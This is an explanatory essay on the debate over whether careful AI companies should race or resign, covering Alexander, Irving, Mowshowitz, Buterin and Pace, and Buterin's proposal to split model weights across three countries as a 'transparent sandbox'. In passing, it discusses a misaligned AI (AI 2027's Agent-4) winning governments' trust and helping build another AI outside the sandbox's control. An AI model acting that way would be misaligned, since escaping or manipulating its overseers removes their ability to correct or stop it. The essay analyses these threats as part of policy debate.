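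AI 2027's slowdown ending closely resembles a successful Plan C, and it turns out well only because OpenBrain's safety work succeeds. OpenBrain absorbs most of its American competitors' computing power, so if that work had failed unnoticed, the world would have had even fewer independent AIs than before.

### Pauses that don't amount to surrender

Some of Alexander's critics think he made the choice too stark. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which a leading company publicly stops its research on making AI more capable, then resumes training if this doesn't lead others to pause. The company wouldn't have to fire anyone, because the staff could work on alignment and on products. It could also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with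 competitors. Irving thinks Alexander's conclusions don't hold for this kind of plan.

For example, if a company that is three months ahead pauses for one month and its competitors don't, it will still be about two months ahead. That is a small loss for testing whether its competitors would rather stop. A company only two weeks ahead would fall behind if it paused for that long.

Alexander's supporters might reply that a company could promise to stop if the others do. Irving doubts that this is easier than getting a company to stop first. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had paused, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

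Mowshowitz also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best and may well not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable forms of SURA would on balance slightly help even Plan C, as long as not every careful person leaves the field. He also warns that building superintelligence could end in disaster even if the alignment problem can be solved.

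### Buterin's objection to a long lead

According to Mowshowitz's summary of *Against SURA*, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions: alignment is almost hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help the campaign for a pause. Buterin's critique of AI 2027 gives another reason. Even if alignment is fairly likely to succeed, a long lead leaves people without countermeasures if alignment fails.

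In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin uses one of Alexander's own essays to argue against him on ethical grounds. In that essay, Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both sides. Buterin considers Plan C the exact opposite of this ideal, because a faster AI program strengthens whoever has it, whether or not they deserve to win.

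He adds a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly on this test because only one side can be ahead. Developers in San Francisco and Beijing could each sincerely believe they were the careful ones, which would give each a reason to go faster. Cleaning the air does better, because if every city installs filters, each city is safer and none becomes a greater threat to the others.

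This is a good argument against recommending Plan C to everyone, but it doesn't show that a particular careful company should stop. Alexander can answer that the race already exists and that some company will be ahead. The argument also treats all the competitors as morally alike. If one company spent five times as much on safety as the next, it would matter which one was ahead.

EconoTimes covered the later parts of Buterin's essay in two short articles. One of them, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), reports his fear that several companies following Plan C would end up racing each other. Each might see a competitor's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them said they were protecting the public. The need to stay ahead would push them to keep secrets and trust fewer people. They would then be unlikely to agree on the pause that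 Plan C depends on.

Buterin also doubts that the winner would share the benefits fairly. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his view that plans to share AI wealth could mainly help citizens of the company's own country and leave most other people without a legal claim. This gives other countries a reason to resist a leading company even if its AI is perfectly aligned with its makers.

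These articles are loose summaries. They say Plan C includes stopping everyone else's AI development worldwide, but in Buterin's own outline only the careful companies pause. A company that tried to stop everyone else by force would be much more alarming than one that used its lead to do safety research.

### Shared control of one AI

Buterin's alternative combines widely available defensive AI with checks on the most powerful systems. EconoTimes reports that he defends publishing model weights because it could reduce closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. He also wants cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

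His most unusual suggestion is a "transparent sandbox". EconoTimes reports that different jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so the early layers could, for example, be in Canada, the middle ones in India and the last ones in Brazil. Every request would have to pass through all three countries, and any of them could stop the model by turning off its part. A thief would have to steal all three parts to get the whole model. If each part had a 20 percent chance of being stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance of all three being stolen would be less than 1 percent.

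Splitting a model in this way seems incompatible with publishing its weights, since nobody can withhold a part that people have already downloaded. The essay's plan may explain the conflict. Buterin announces a final section on what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights. The sandbox seems to belong there. It would give people who find his usual approach too risky another option besides trusting a single company.

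The sandbox would help with some of the problems in AI 2027. OpenBrain couldn't keep using Agent-4 after a 6–4 vote if three governments each had an off switch. But all three governments could come to trust a misaligned AI, particularly if it brought them cures and economic growth. The AI could also give people instructions for building another AI outside the sandbox. And governments would have to make a company hand over its most valuable product before the company became too powerful to force, so the sandbox depends on early political action as much as a treaty does.

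### Alexander's reply

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepts that those companies may fail to agree on a pause, but denies that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails.

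He compares this to four other situations. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because if good people left, bad ones would dominate public debate. He admits none of these comparisons is perfect.

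Pace offers different ones. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, would reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In another, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they promise to make safe once everyone has joined.

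Alexander's examples leave out the main danger in AI 2027, which is that the careful side's AI turns against it. Ukraine's weapons don't choose their own targets, and a country's missiles don't develop their own goals. Pace's social network example captures this danger much better. But the government in his Mexican example can stop both armed groups. Alexander would want a government to stop every AI company if it could, and Plan C is meant for a world where nobody can stop them all.

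Neither set covers defense in much detail. Alexander and Pace discuss who should lead the AI race and whether anyone should take part in it, respectively, but Buterin's critique of AI 2027 also depends on what everyone else can do in the meantime.

### Can a lead protect people?

A long lead can help defenders. Project Glasswing could give them a head start only because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. A company following Plan C could do the same on a larger scale by using part of its lead to verify the software that runs power grids and hospitals, design better virus tests and publish the results.

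Such a company would still be the only one with the best tools, so the results would be only as trustworthy as its AI. People could still rely on finished masks they had tested and proofs they had checked with their own software. But they would be vulnerable if the defenses needed constant updates from the company, or if only its AI could recognize a new virus. A leading company that wanted people to be able to resist it would therefore have to give away working defenses and the means to maintain them, not just access to its AI.

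Speed makes this harder because the company can't put the same people and computers to work on public defenses and alignment at once. If it has only the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C, its leaders may well put alignment first. Buterin would see that as when people outside the company most need their own AI.

Stopping unilaterally doesn't reliably give it to them. Suppose two careful companies are one month apart, a careless company is two months behind them, and the next competitor is another seven months back. If both careful companies stop for good, the careless one will eventually pass them and have a seven-month lead over everyone still racing. The leader would be more dominant and less careful than before, so SURA would have made Buterin's problem worse, unless the resignations led governments to act or the competitor at the back caught up.

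Perhaps for this reason, Buterin doesn't present quitting as the only honorable choice. According to EconoTimes, he describes SURA as one option for people who consider their work too dangerous; others are doing work that purely benefits society or leaving the field quietly. An engineer who left a leading company to build virus sensors or verify a city's water controls would slow the company slightly and strengthen the people who might have to resist its AI.
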